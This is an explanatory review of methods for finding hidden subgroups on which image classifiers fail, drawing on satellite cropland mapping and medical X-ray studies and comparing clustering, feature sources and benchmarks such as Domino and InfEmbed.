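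A region with images in both slices would be even more informative. Suppose one region had 15 images in each slice, and the model classified all 15 correctly in one slice but only 2 in the other. The images would share a climate and a scene, so neither climate nor season would explain the gap. Crop type, field size, the mixture of classes in each patch and label errors would become more likely causes.

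Isolating the effect of season requires several images of the same ground. One could take the patches in the weak slice, download Sentinel-2 images of them from other months and run the same classifier without retraining it. The labels could stay the same, since a field seldom changes from cropland to permanent grassland within a few months. If accuracy rose from 10% in one month to 80% in another, season would be the cause. *SeasoNet* (2022) would allow a larger test. It has about 1.76 million Sentinel-2 images from Germany, showing the same ground in all four seasons. Its classes differ from those of DFC2020, so one would need to match them first.

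Isolating the effect of climate would require comparing places at the same stage of the farming year, not just in the same calendar month. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025), a study of how satellite models perform on unfamiliar images, takes April to June as the planting period in the northern hemisphere and October to December in the southern. These windows are rough, because crops and growing seasons vary within each hemisphere.

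### Evidence from other models

Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021), in *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*, tested the effects of season and place separately. They used SEN12MS, a collection of 180,662 patches from 252 scenes around the world. For each continent, they trained a network on four fifths of the scenes, then tested it on the remaining fifth and on the other continents. They did the same with seasons. They measured the share of pixels that each network labelled correctly.

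Averaged over the six continents, a network's accuracy was 68% on the continent it was trained on and 52% elsewhere. The network trained on Europe was about 28 points less accurate in Africa, though the paper's text and table give different figures. The text gives 70.5% in Europe and 42.4% in Africa, while the table gives 79.2% and 51.0%. The network trained on North America was an exception, doing better on four other continents than at home.

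Hu and colleagues conclude that accuracy also tends to fall in an unfamiliar season, though by less. Their own results hardly support this:

| Season used for training | Tested on spring | Tested on summer | Tested on autumn | Tested on winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 51.8% | 53.7% | 56.9% | 57.0% |
| Summer | 53.2% | 61.8% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Autumn | 50.8% | 48.4% | 49.5% | 59.5% |
| Winter | 49.4% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 52.2% |

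Only the network trained on summer did best in its own season. On average, the networks scored 53.8% in the season they were trained on and 54.0% in the others, so there was no overall drop outside the training season.

This doesn't rule out season as a cause of the weak cropland slice. The experiment was too noisy to reveal a small effect, since accuracy varied widely from scene to scene and each home-season figure came from only about 9 to 17 scenes. The reference labels were only about 81% accurate. The mix of places also changed with the season, with 24% of the winter scenes but only 6% of the summer ones coming from Africa. Most importantly, Hu and colleagues merged herbaceous crops with natural grassland into one class. Mistaking wheat for pasture in spring would not have lowered a network's measured accuracy, so the experiment couldn't detect the confusion that the cropland study reports.

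The region-by-region results in *Better, Not Just More* are also evidence that location matters, with a similar limitation. In another of its experiments, the team described each DFC2020 patch by the average and spread of its brightness in the ten bands. They trained a random forest on six regions and tested it on the seventh, for each region in turn. Accuracy ranged from 26% in Khabarovsk to 81% in Cape Town, and the other five regions fell between 50% and 69%. These figures cover all classes together, so a region with a lot of easily recognised land cover could score well even if the model classified its cropland badly. Each region also has only one scene, so the differences in accuracy may partly be due to season.

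The team then gave more weight to training images that resembled those of the test region. This improved accuracy in five of the seven regions, by 6.3 points in the Black Forest and by less in the other four. When the test region was Mumbai, the most relevant images came from Bandar Anzali and Mexico City. Mexico City is on the other side of the world, so the team attributes its relevance to a shared arid climate. But the weights depend on brightness in each band, which changes with the season as well as with climate.

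Clusters can follow geography even when the algorithm isn't given locations. Hu and colleagues also ran k-means with 16 clusters on the average band values of the SEN12MS patches. Two of the desert clusters came almost entirely from Africa and Asia, and two clusters of snowy landscapes came only from North America. The cropland slices could likewise correspond to two different places.

Ekim and colleagues found a subtler sign of location in a network's internal activations. They trained a simple classifier on the activations for EuroSAT images to tell eastern Europe from western Europe. Given one image from each region, it would correctly pick out the eastern one about 91% of the time. This shows that images from different parts of one continent can be distinguished in a latent space, but not that a land-cover model does worse on either part.

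Their test of a model that outlines farm fields is more relevant to that question. The model received two images of each location, one from the planting season and one from the harvest, but still performed poorly in some countries, including Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam. Using images from two seasons evidently doesn't remove the differences between places, although the quality of the reference labels may also vary by country.

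### Why cropland can look like grassland

Wheat, barley and other cereals are grasses. A field of young wheat is an even green surface, much like a meadow. The wheat later turns yellow, and after the harvest the field may be stubble or bare soil while a nearby pasture is still green. An image from one date may therefore miss the period when the two are easiest to tell apart. That period depends on the crop and the climate, so the effect of season can also depend on place.

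Many crop maps use repeated observations for this reason. In *From parcel to continental scale*, d'Andrimont, Verhegghen and colleagues (2021) mapped crops across the European Union from radar measurements averaged over ten-day periods from January to July. The radar signal depends on the size, angle and water content of leaves, and it changes when cereals form ears. They also trained separate models for the Mediterranean and the rest of the Union to allow for differences in climate and ecology.

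Maps made from repeated observations can still miss a lot of cropland. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) cites an evaluation of the Copernicus global map, whose inputs include statistics on how vegetation changes over time. The map's overall accuracy in Africa was 80.1%, but its recall for cropland was only 57.3%. At the map's resolution of 100 metres, many small fields would share a pixel with other vegetation.

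Shape and texture can help identify cropland when images from only one date are available, since ploughed rows and straight field edges distinguish farmland from natural grass. In the DFC2020 contest, one winning team raised its accuracy on cropland pixels from 54.4% to 59.4% by adding measures of texture, but still missed about two in five. Newer models have related difficulties. *Few-Shot Remote Sensing Image Scene Classification with CLIP and Prompt Learning* (Dimitrovski, Spasev and Kitanovski, 2025) reports that a general model of images and text, adapted to nine collections of aerial and satellite pictures, systematically confused similar kinds of vegetation.

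Some of the confusion comes from how the classes are defined. The European land survey that d'Andrimont and colleagues used counts temporary grassland as cropland, because it is part of a crop rotation. They moved it to their grassland class, and moved bare farmland into the class for arable land. A field sown with grass for two years between wheat crops is therefore cropland in the survey but grassland in their classes, and no one can tell which label is right from how the field looked on the day of the image.

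## What has clustering found and missed in medical images?

Nobody has checked what the two cropland slices have in common, so we can't tell from them whether clustering finds meaningful groups. Medical images allow a stricter test because doctors have labelled some of the subgroups. In a study first circulated in 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means within single classes and counted how many members of each known subgroup fell into each cluster.

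### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The team tested an existing network on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions. The problem first came up in an error audit, and a radiologist then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

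| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The recall figures use a threshold so low that the model correctly clears only half of the patients without a collapsed lung.

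A patient with a drain is already being treated and is at almost no risk from the collapsed lung, but an untreated collapse can be fatal. The model therefore does worst on the patients who most need it. By the radiologist's count, 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the figure for the whole class mostly reflects patients a doctor has already diagnosed. The drain is a spurious correlate, a feature that accompanies the class without defining it. Drains may not explain the whole gap, since radiologists also often miss small untreated collapses.

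The team then clustered the images of collapsed lungs by their pre-softmax feature vectors, the numbers the network uses to compute its final probabilities. They picked one cluster with a high error rate and one with a low error rate, using the rule described earlier, which tries several values of k. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster.

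The contrast is striking, but k-means may still have missed most of the untreated patients. If k was 2, the two clusters cover the whole class, and their drain rates average to 80% only if the high-error cluster holds about 6% of the images. That cluster would then contain a quarter of the collapsed lungs without drains, and the rest would be in the "good" cluster. The radiologist had also found the problem before anyone ran k-means. The experiment therefore shows that clustering can recover a known subgroup, but not that a doctor who saw only the clusters would have recognised it.

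Other teams have found the same gap. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without for a model trained on 24,000 images. But collapsed lungs with and without drains overlapped considerably in that model's latent space, which would make them harder to separate by clustering. The drain is still a common test case, as in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026).

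Some models avoid this gap. In *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) built a system that first locates the lungs and then also examines the patches most likely to show a collapse. It performed about equally well on x-rays with and without chest tubes. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification*, a study that the network's developer presents on its website, found no subgroup of collapsed lungs on which a more comprehensively trained network did meaningfully worse than on the whole test set.

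### Why the bone X-rays didn't separate

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues repeated the clustering on MURA, a set of limb X-rays that radiologists labelled "normal" or "abnormal", and on the photographs of CIFAR-100. The table gives each subgroup's share of its class and of the two clusters the rule selected.

| Class | Subgroup | Whole class | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
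| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Carnivores | Bears | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Outdoor scenes | Forest | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Household objects | Lamps | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Metal implants | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Abnormal bone X-ray | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 12% | 8% |

On the bone X-rays, the two clusters differ by only 3 and 4 points, although the model's AUC was 0.98 for metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall. One likely reason for the low figure is that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, and the changes are also subtle.

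The clusters failed to separate the implants, even though implants are about the most visible thing on an X-ray. The networks' training tasks are a likelier explanation than subtlety. The chest model apparently used drains as evidence of a collapsed lung, so a drain would have moved an image's feature vector a long way. The bone model was trained to distinguish abnormal images from normal ones. Implants and fractures both count as abnormal, so training would have done little to separate their feature vectors. K-means may also have split the bone images by body part, since they show different joints and bones.

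The rule for choosing clusters may also be partly to blame. Degenerative disease makes up 43% of the class but no more than 12% of either selected cluster, so most of these images must be outside the two clusters. If all the percentages describe the same images, the two clusters can't hold more than 42% of the class, because each has at least 26% implants and the class has only 11%. K-means may have put much of the degenerative disease into another cluster, which the rule then discarded. An analyst could have checked for this by looking at every cluster.

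A minimum cluster size can also hide weak subgroups. The hip-fracture model described earlier was weakest on 81 cervical fractures and 38 subtle ones. The team reports no clustering of those images, but a rule that ignores clusters of 100 or fewer images could not have returned either subgroup as its own cluster. The model caught 95.7% of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures, so rarity alone didn't make a fracture hard to detect. Recall at the threshold in use differed significantly for the hip subgroups, but their AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall 0.994, so an audit based only on AUC would have missed the problem.

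Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call their clustering only a first attempt, and say it is not yet known whether such clusters are useful in practice. They also say the failure on degenerative disease probably matters little to patients, because the condition is rarely urgent or unexpected.

### A newer method and an unexpected cable

Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, returned to collapsed lungs with a more careful procedure. They used CXR-14 and a second collection, CheXpert, kept one image per patient, and trained a classifier on each of ten random splits of the data. They took feature vectors from the classifier and compressed them to 128 numbers with an added layer, which they trained to predict the diagnosis so that the compression would preserve what the classifier relies on. They then clustered patients with and without the condition separately, using a Gaussian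 mixture and choosing the number of clusters by BIC.

They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the model's confidence that the patient has the condition and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A lower score is better. Since a small cluster can score badly by chance, they resampled each cluster many times to get a range of scores, and chose as worst the cluster whose range had the highest lower end.

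Drains again stood out. The model was more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was visible, in both collections, in both sexes, and whether or not the lung had collapsed. Its scores were worse for collapsed lungs without drains and for other patients with them. (One sentence in the paper describes the drain rates of the weak slices the other way round, which conflicts with these comparisons and is probably a slip.)

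The finding helped explain why earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In CheXpert, about half of both men and women with a collapsed lung had a drain. Among patients without a collapsed lung, drains were more common in men (23.0%) than in women (14.7%), so a model that relies on drains should give more false alarms for men. When Olesen and colleagues equalised the drain rates in the test set, the difference in AUC between the sexes was no longer significant (p > 0.1, compared with p < 0.001 before).

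This is decent evidence that drains account for much of the gap, but it doesn't prove that they account for all of it. A non-significant difference can still be real, and the ten splits drew on the same patients, so the p-values are hard to interpret. Other illnesses also differed between the best and worst slices. The drain labels are another weakness, since Olesen and colleagues found drains in 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with collapsed lungs in CXR-14, far below the 80% in the earlier study. The earlier study's own AUCs also fit a lower rate. If all three AUCs were calculated using the same patients without the condition, the overall 0.87 would be a weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, which implies that about 59% of patients with collapsed lungs had drains.

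The same procedure turned up something new for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung's tissue. Looking through the best and worst slices, the team noticed the cables of heart monitors (ECG). They labelled 100 random images from each slice:

| Patients | Cables in the worst slice | Cables in the best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The pattern is consistent with a model that treats cables as a sign of disease. Nobody had labelled cables in advance, and 400 labels were enough to see the difference, so clustering saved a lot of work. However, the labellers weren't radiologists, and the team didn't remove cables from any images to see whether the predictions changed. The table also shows only differences in what the images contain, not the size of the accuracy gap.

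### Fifteen groups of X-rays and moles

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* measured accuracy gaps directly, on much larger test sets. One had 22,281 chest X-rays, which the model classified by whether they showed an enlarged heart, and the other had 68,496 pictures of skin lesions, which it classified as benign or malignant. The team took features from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and clustered them together with the classifier's predictions into 15 groups. They fitted the groups on validation images, then assigned the test images to them. Unlike the slices discussed so far, each group could contain both classes.

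On the chest X-rays, most groups had about 90% accuracy, but some were below 60%. On the skin lesions, the model was right on only 5% of one group, which contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones.

The errors behind that 5% accuracy are almost all false alarms. The model got about 37 of the 738 lesions right, and only 17 were malignant, so it must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. Such a result is likely because the predictions influenced the clustering. Images that the model called malignant tended to end up together, and malignant lesions are rare. If the model had called every lesion in this group malignant, its accuracy would have been 2.3%. The group may still have a useful visual theme, but its low accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

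*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* checked its method by adding two kinds of artificial mark to X-rays and treating one as unrecorded. The discovered groups had accuracies quite close to those of the hidden subgroups, although one group matched none of them. The same check can't be done on real images because their hidden subgroups are unknown. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer asked how many images each group contained, and another pointed out that there were no significance tests. The team promised to add the group sizes and left the tests for later work.

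Two papers from 2026 vary the method further. *SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues) adapts it to models that outline structures in medical images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu) clusters X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail instead of by learned features.

### Are the gaps larger than those between recorded groups?

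In the 2025 study, splitting the chest X-rays by sex, age and other recorded attributes revealed no group with accuracy below 60%. The groups that clustering found barely corresponded to sex, age or ethnicity. The groups found in the skin images did correspond to the colour and size of the lesion, but splitting by colour or size alone didn't reveal the same gaps in performance.

The best and worst of 15 groups tend to differ more by chance than the best and worst of two or three, which accounts for part of any such difference, but the effect should be small here. Fifteen equal groups would have about 1,485 X-rays each, and if the model were 85% accurate on all of them, the best and worst would typically differ by about three points. Chance could produce a gap of more than 30 points only if some groups were tiny.

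*Beyond Metadata* provides another comparison, on retina photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Its method, CAPRA, predicts attributes such as age, sex and image quality from each image, corrects the predictions using a small set of images with known attributes, and forms groups from the results instead of looking for clusters. The table gives the performance gap between groups, in percentage points.

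| Basis of the groups | Retina | Skin | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | 4.9 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Image features alone | 38.6 | 51.0 | 81.3 |
| Clusters of explanation heatmaps (ExMap) | 36.3 | 51.4 | 63.1 |
| Attributes predicted by CAPRA | 19.0 | 10.8 | 22.5 |

Groups based on image features again have larger gaps than recorded groups, on all three kinds of image. But *Beyond Metadata* treats a smaller gap as better, while the 2025 study treats a larger one as a success. Neither rule works by itself. Anyone can produce a gap of 100 points by putting all the model's mistakes in one group and all its correct answers in another, without learning anything about the images. A small gap may mean that each group mixes cases the model handles well with cases it handles badly. CAPRA's gap on skin lesions is 10.8 points, less than a third of the gap found using the recorded attributes.

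CAPRA's groups have names, and on retina photographs they agreed with the most important recorded attribute for 83.3% of images, compared with 37.6% for groups based on image features alone. But somebody has to list the attributes first, so CAPRA would find the chest-drain problem only if "chest drain" were on the list.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, show that recorded information can also identify a weak group better than image features do. They trained X-ray classifiers with deliberate weaknesses, then checked how many of the ten images most typical of a discovered slice belonged to the planted weak group. When the weakness concerned side-view X-rays, which were rare in training, the share was 62% using image features and 91% using only the text of the metadata, which records the view. Among all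 misclassified images, it was 30%. When the weakness came from wrong labels on front-view images, the share was 67% both using image features and among all misclassified images, and 36% using metadata alone. The slice figures are generous because the team reported whichever of up to five slices best matched the planted group, and a real auditor wouldn't know which slice that was.

An audit based on records can miss the cause of errors if the records don't describe it. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, found that models more often missed abnormalities with architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of breast tissue, even after accounting for race, age and breast density. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, but density affected the rate of false alarms.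 An audit by race and density would have revealed some of the false alarms but overlooked the feature linked to missed findings.

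## Which feature vectors should be clustered?

Clustering can only separate images whose feature vectors differ. The metal implants that k-means failed to isolate on the bone X-rays might have formed a cluster in another network's vectors. Analysts can choose from four main sources of feature vectors.

| Source | What the vectors tend to keep | What they tend to lose | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|---|
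| A late layer of the classifier under test | Differences that affect its predictions | Differences between images that should get the same label | Access to the classifier's layers |
| A separate self-supervised network | Most of what distinguishes one image from another | Whatever its training altered at random, such as framing or colour | A network trained on similar images |
| An image-text network such as CLIP | Things that captions mention | Details that captions leave out | A network trained on captions or reports from the same field |
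| Influence embeddings | Which training examples helped or hurt each prediction | Visual differences that have no bearing on the errors | The training data and the classifier's internals |

### Neural collapse

A late layer of the classifier is the natural source of feature vectors, because they take almost no extra computation to obtain and they determine the predictions. But the classifier is trained to give all cropland the same label, whatever the crop or season, so differences within the class may be small in these vectors.

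Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far this goes. They trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, and continued long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The feature vectors in each class drew ever closer to the class average, an effect they named neural collapse. If h is the vector of a training image and μ_c is the average for its class, then

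Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which measures how widely the vectors spread around their class averages. Papyan and colleagues also found that networks increasingly predicted the class whose average was nearest to the image's vector. If the vectors of test images collapsed in the same way, every cropland image's vector would equal the average of the class that the network predicts for it. K-means could then only separate cropland images predicted as "Cropland" from those predicted as "Grassland", which the confusion matrix already does.

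In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the spread within classes often vanished for training images but remained for test images, which helps slice discovery. In some settings, networks with more collapse also produced features that worked worse on a new task. Very long training may therefore make a classifier's features less useful for other purposes, including clustering.

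Even the training images' vectors keep some structure within a class. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its vectors formed five tight groups. Within each group, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions and ran k-means with k = 2. They then trained a simple classifier on the same vectors, using the ten clusters as labels. It recognised the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

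The remaining differences are tiny compared with the distances between classes, but that doesn't affect k-means when it runs within one class. In Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's networks, for example, the spread of each class relative to the whole dataset fell sharply in the second-to-last layer, while their measures of how well subgroups separated within a class held up.

Airplanes and dogs are an easy case, though. When Yang and colleagues trained on the natural broad classes of CIFAR-100, the vectors for bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, though separate from those for buses, pickup trucks and trains. The vectors for crabs and lobsters were also mixed together. A weak slice of cropland probably resembles other cropland more than a dog resembles an airplane. The effect also depends on the network design, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

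In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the feature vectors formed ten clusters early in training, and these merged into five later. So an analyst who has saved an earlier version of a classifier could try clustering that version's feature vectors, then measuring the final version's accuracy on each cluster.

### Networks trained for another purpose

A self-supervised network learns without class labels, so its training doesn't explicitly push the feature vectors of a class together. The SimCLR network behind the cropland slices was trained to distinguish individual images, which encouraged it to keep many details that a land-cover classifier could drop. The details it loses depend on how its training altered the copies of each image. If the alterations include random changes of colour, for example, the network learns to give less weight to colour, which could make green and ripe wheat harder to distinguish.

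Lowe and colleagues compared self-supervised networks with networks trained on labels, all using ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The label-trained networks generally produced better clusters on photographs like ImageNet's. Most of the self-supervised networks did better on very different images, such as satellite images, faces and tumour tissue, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Further training on ImageNet labels tended to improve the self-supervised networks' clusters on images like ImageNet's and worsen them on the very different ones.

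The study judged clusters by how well they matched the existing labels, which isn't quite the right measure for finding slices. On photographs of house numbers, the clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit they showed. That is a failure if the goal is to recover the digits, but colour and font may be exactly the right divisions for splitting the class of 3s.

Fine distinctions are harder to recover by clustering. When Lowe and colleagues clustered photographs of plants and animals, the clusters agreed best with broad biological groups such as orders, and much less with species. Slices of one class may differ as subtly as related species.

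Backgrounds also influence the clusters. In another test, the images showed objects pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Switching to random backgrounds lowered the agreement score by 11 points for a label-trained ResNet-50 and by 12 to 18 points for three self-supervised versions. This sensitivity helps in finding weak slices defined by the background, such as cows on a beach, but makes it harder to find those defined by the object itself.

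CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text, so its vectors are likely to reflect things people write about, such as snow, vintage cars or a person's hat. That text seldom describes sensor noise or the texture of lung tissue. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that CLIP is likely to represent specialised images such as X-rays poorly. For their X-ray experiments, they trained image-text networks on scans paired with radiologists' reports.

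### The Domino benchmark

A fair comparison of features needs weak slices whose members are already known. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, which they call settings, each with a dataset, a trained classifier and at least one planted slice. They started from data with detailed labels, hid those labels from the slice discovery method, and caused failures in three ways:

- **Rare slices:** they reduced a subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
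- **Correlated slices:** they selected examples so that the class label had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 with some other attribute. The weak slice consists of examples that break the pattern, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain.
- **Mislabelled slices:** they gave wrong labels to between 1% and 30% of a subclass.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset and kept the setting only if accuracy was more than 10 points lower on the planted slice than elsewhere.

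| Data | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

A slice discovery method fits its slices on validation data and applies them to test data. For each discovered slice, the benchmark takes the ten test examples that most strongly belong to it and counts how many come from the planted slice. If seven do, the precision-at-10 is 0.7. The method's score is the highest precision-at-10 among its discovered slices.

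This score suits an analyst who looks at the top few images in each slice, but it is generous, because a real analyst doesn't know which slice matches best. It also doesn't reflect how much of the planted slice the method found. Ten correct images would get a perfect score even if another 200 members of the planted slice were in other clusters.

A trained classifier can also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that finds such a group gets no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added settings with simulated predictions, where errors outside the planted slice are random. A simulated classifier has no layers to take features from, so these settings can only be used to compare features from other networks.

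To compare features, the team kept Domino's clustering model the same and changed only the vectors. On photographs with trained classifiers, CLIP did no better than BiT, a network pre-trained on a large set of labelled images. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points in average precision. With simulated predictions, CLIP scored 0.57, 9 points above BiT and 23 above a network with random weights.

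The classifier's own features came much closer to CLIP on correlated slices. As with the chest drains, a classifier that relies on a correlate has to represent it somewhere in its vectors. It doesn't have to represent a rare subclass, because a few unusual images hardly affect training and it can do well overall without learning what they have in common. It probably doesn't have to represent a subclass whose images are randomly mislabelled either, because recognising that subclass does little to improve its predictions.

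X-rays showed the same pattern. The classifier's own features did worst on rare and mislabelled slices but were competitive on correlated ones.

The 15-point gap may not apply to every classifier. The benchmark's image classifiers were ResNet-18s that started from random weights and trained for at most ten passes through the data, while CLIP and BiT had been trained on far more images. A classifier built on a large pre-trained network would probably have richer features of its own. BiT matched CLIP on trained classifiers, which suggests that broad training mattered more than text. The comparison on photographs didn't include a self-supervised network, so we don't know whether one would have done as well.

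Training on text made more difference in specialised fields. With simulated predictions, features from a network trained on X-rays and their reports scored 0.765, compared with 0.695 for BiT. On brain recordings, features trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.697, compared with 0.532 for features from an ordinary seizure classifier. But the planted X-ray slices came from recorded attributes, many of which doctors would mention in a report. Features trained on reports may have less of an advantage when a slice is weak because of something doctors don't write down.

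Concept bottleneck models offer another kind of feature, since they first predict named attributes and then use them to choose a label. *CB-SLICE* (2026) searches for slices in these models. On Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it reports precision up to about 65 points higher than the method of Sohoni and colleagues. However, it forms slices only from misclassified images, so the features may not be the main reason for the improvement.

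### Influence embeddings

Images can look alike and still be misclassified for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, propose grouping test examples by the training examples that affected their predictions. A slice is coherent in their sense if its errors are "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, works as follows:

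1. For each example, calculate the gradient of the loss. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and the gradient describes how it would change with each of the model's parameters.
2. Estimate how the loss on a test example z would change if one removed a training example z′ and retrained the model. The influence function gives this estimate, up to a constant, without any retraining:

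   I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters.
3. In principle, list the influence of every training example on z. This list, E(z), describes where the prediction came from, but it would have a million entries for a million training images.
4. Replace the list with a short vector μ(z), usually of 100 numbers. InfEmbed approximates H⁻¹ by a product of smaller matrices and constructs the vectors so that μ(z′)·μ(z) equals the approximate influence.
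5. Run k-means on the short vectors of the test examples.

The short vectors are a safe substitute for the long lists. The lists for two test examples a and b differ, at each training example z′, by μ(z′)·(μ(a) − μ(b)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

‖E(a) − E(b)‖² ≤ C ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖²

where C is the sum of ‖μ(z′)‖² over the training set. If two short vectors are close together, the same training examples must have helped and hurt both predictions to a similar degree.

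A simplified case shows why this groups similar mistakes. If one uses only the last layer and leaves out H, the similarity of two examples is

[(y − p)·(y′ − p′)] × [x·x′]

where x is the late-layer feature vector, y is the true label written as ones and zeros, and p lists the predicted probabilities. Suppose the model gives a cropland image a 10% chance of being cropland and 90% of being grassland. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For two such mistakes the first bracket is 1.62, so they are very similar if their feature vectors also point the same way. For one such mistake and a cropland image that the model correctly labels with 95% confidence, the first bracket is only 0.09. For one such mistake and an equally confident mistake in the other direction, grassland taken for cropland, it is −1.62.

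InfEmbed's vectors therefore contain information about the model's errors, unlike the other three kinds. Wang and colleagues tested the method on the trained classifiers of the Domino benchmark. The table gives precision-at-10.

| Data | Method | Rare | Correlated | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Photographs | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chest X-rays | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
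| Chest X-rays | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, with its largest gains on rare slices in images. The two methods differ in their clustering as well as their features, so the features may not explain all of the improvement. On a second benchmark, made of simple artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, but 15% of its findings were false. The next best method found 85%, and 7% of its findings were false. Replacing k-means with two other clustering algorithms hardly changed the share of weaknesses InfEmbed found.

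InfEmbed can also trace a failure back to the training data. In one experiment, the team added an artificial mark to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test images unmarked. The classifier apparently learned to rely on the mark, and InfEmbed found a weak slice of test images from that age group. The team then listed the training images that most increased the loss on the slice, and about 80% of them carried the mark. The other methods' clusters don't provide such a list.

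A classifier can get images wrong for the same reason even when they don't look alike. In a test on ImageNet, one slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that did the most harm to this slice all contained clock hands, which the classifier seems to have confused with thin snakes. Someone who saw only the slice would probably have called it incoherent.

InfEmbed requires the training data and the model's gradients, so it won't work on a model available only through an online service. It needs a lot of computation for a large network, and the experiments sometimes used only some layers and part of the training data. The influence estimates are also approximate. Once the method has produced a list of harmful training images, a person still has to work out which feature of them caused the mistakes.

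### Can a network hide its own failures?

Halimi and colleagues raise a different objection to learned features. Chest X-rays vary with the machine, its settings and the software that processes the image. A good classifier should give the same diagnosis despite these differences, so training encourages it to ignore them. If an unusual setting causes mistakes, the feature vectors may lack the information needed to group the affected images.

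The team therefore measured the images directly. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, from broad shapes (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). The team averaged the strength of the waves at each frequency over all directions to get one curve per image. The distance between two images is one minus the correlation of their curves, so images count as similar if their curves have the same shape, even if one is stronger overall. The team then grouped the images with agglomerative clustering and merged all clusters of fewer than ten images into a single outlier group.

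Classifiers for three lung conditions were trained on X-rays from one hospital and tested on three other collections. The most striking result was for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in one of these collections, where the AUC was 0.835 overall but 0.645 in the worst slice. Splitting the same images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam gave no group below 0.824.

This slice has the same AUC as the outlier group, so it appears to be a mix of leftover images rather than one kind of image. Across the nine combinations of condition and collection, the outliers had a lower AUC than the full test set in seven and a higher one in two. The average absolute difference was 0.103, compared with 0.077 and 0.053 for two existing detectors of unusual images. The larger clusters provide steadier evidence. With k-medoids, a related algorithm, the AUC varied more between clusters than between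 random groups with the same sizes and mix of diagnoses, sometimes nearly twice as much.

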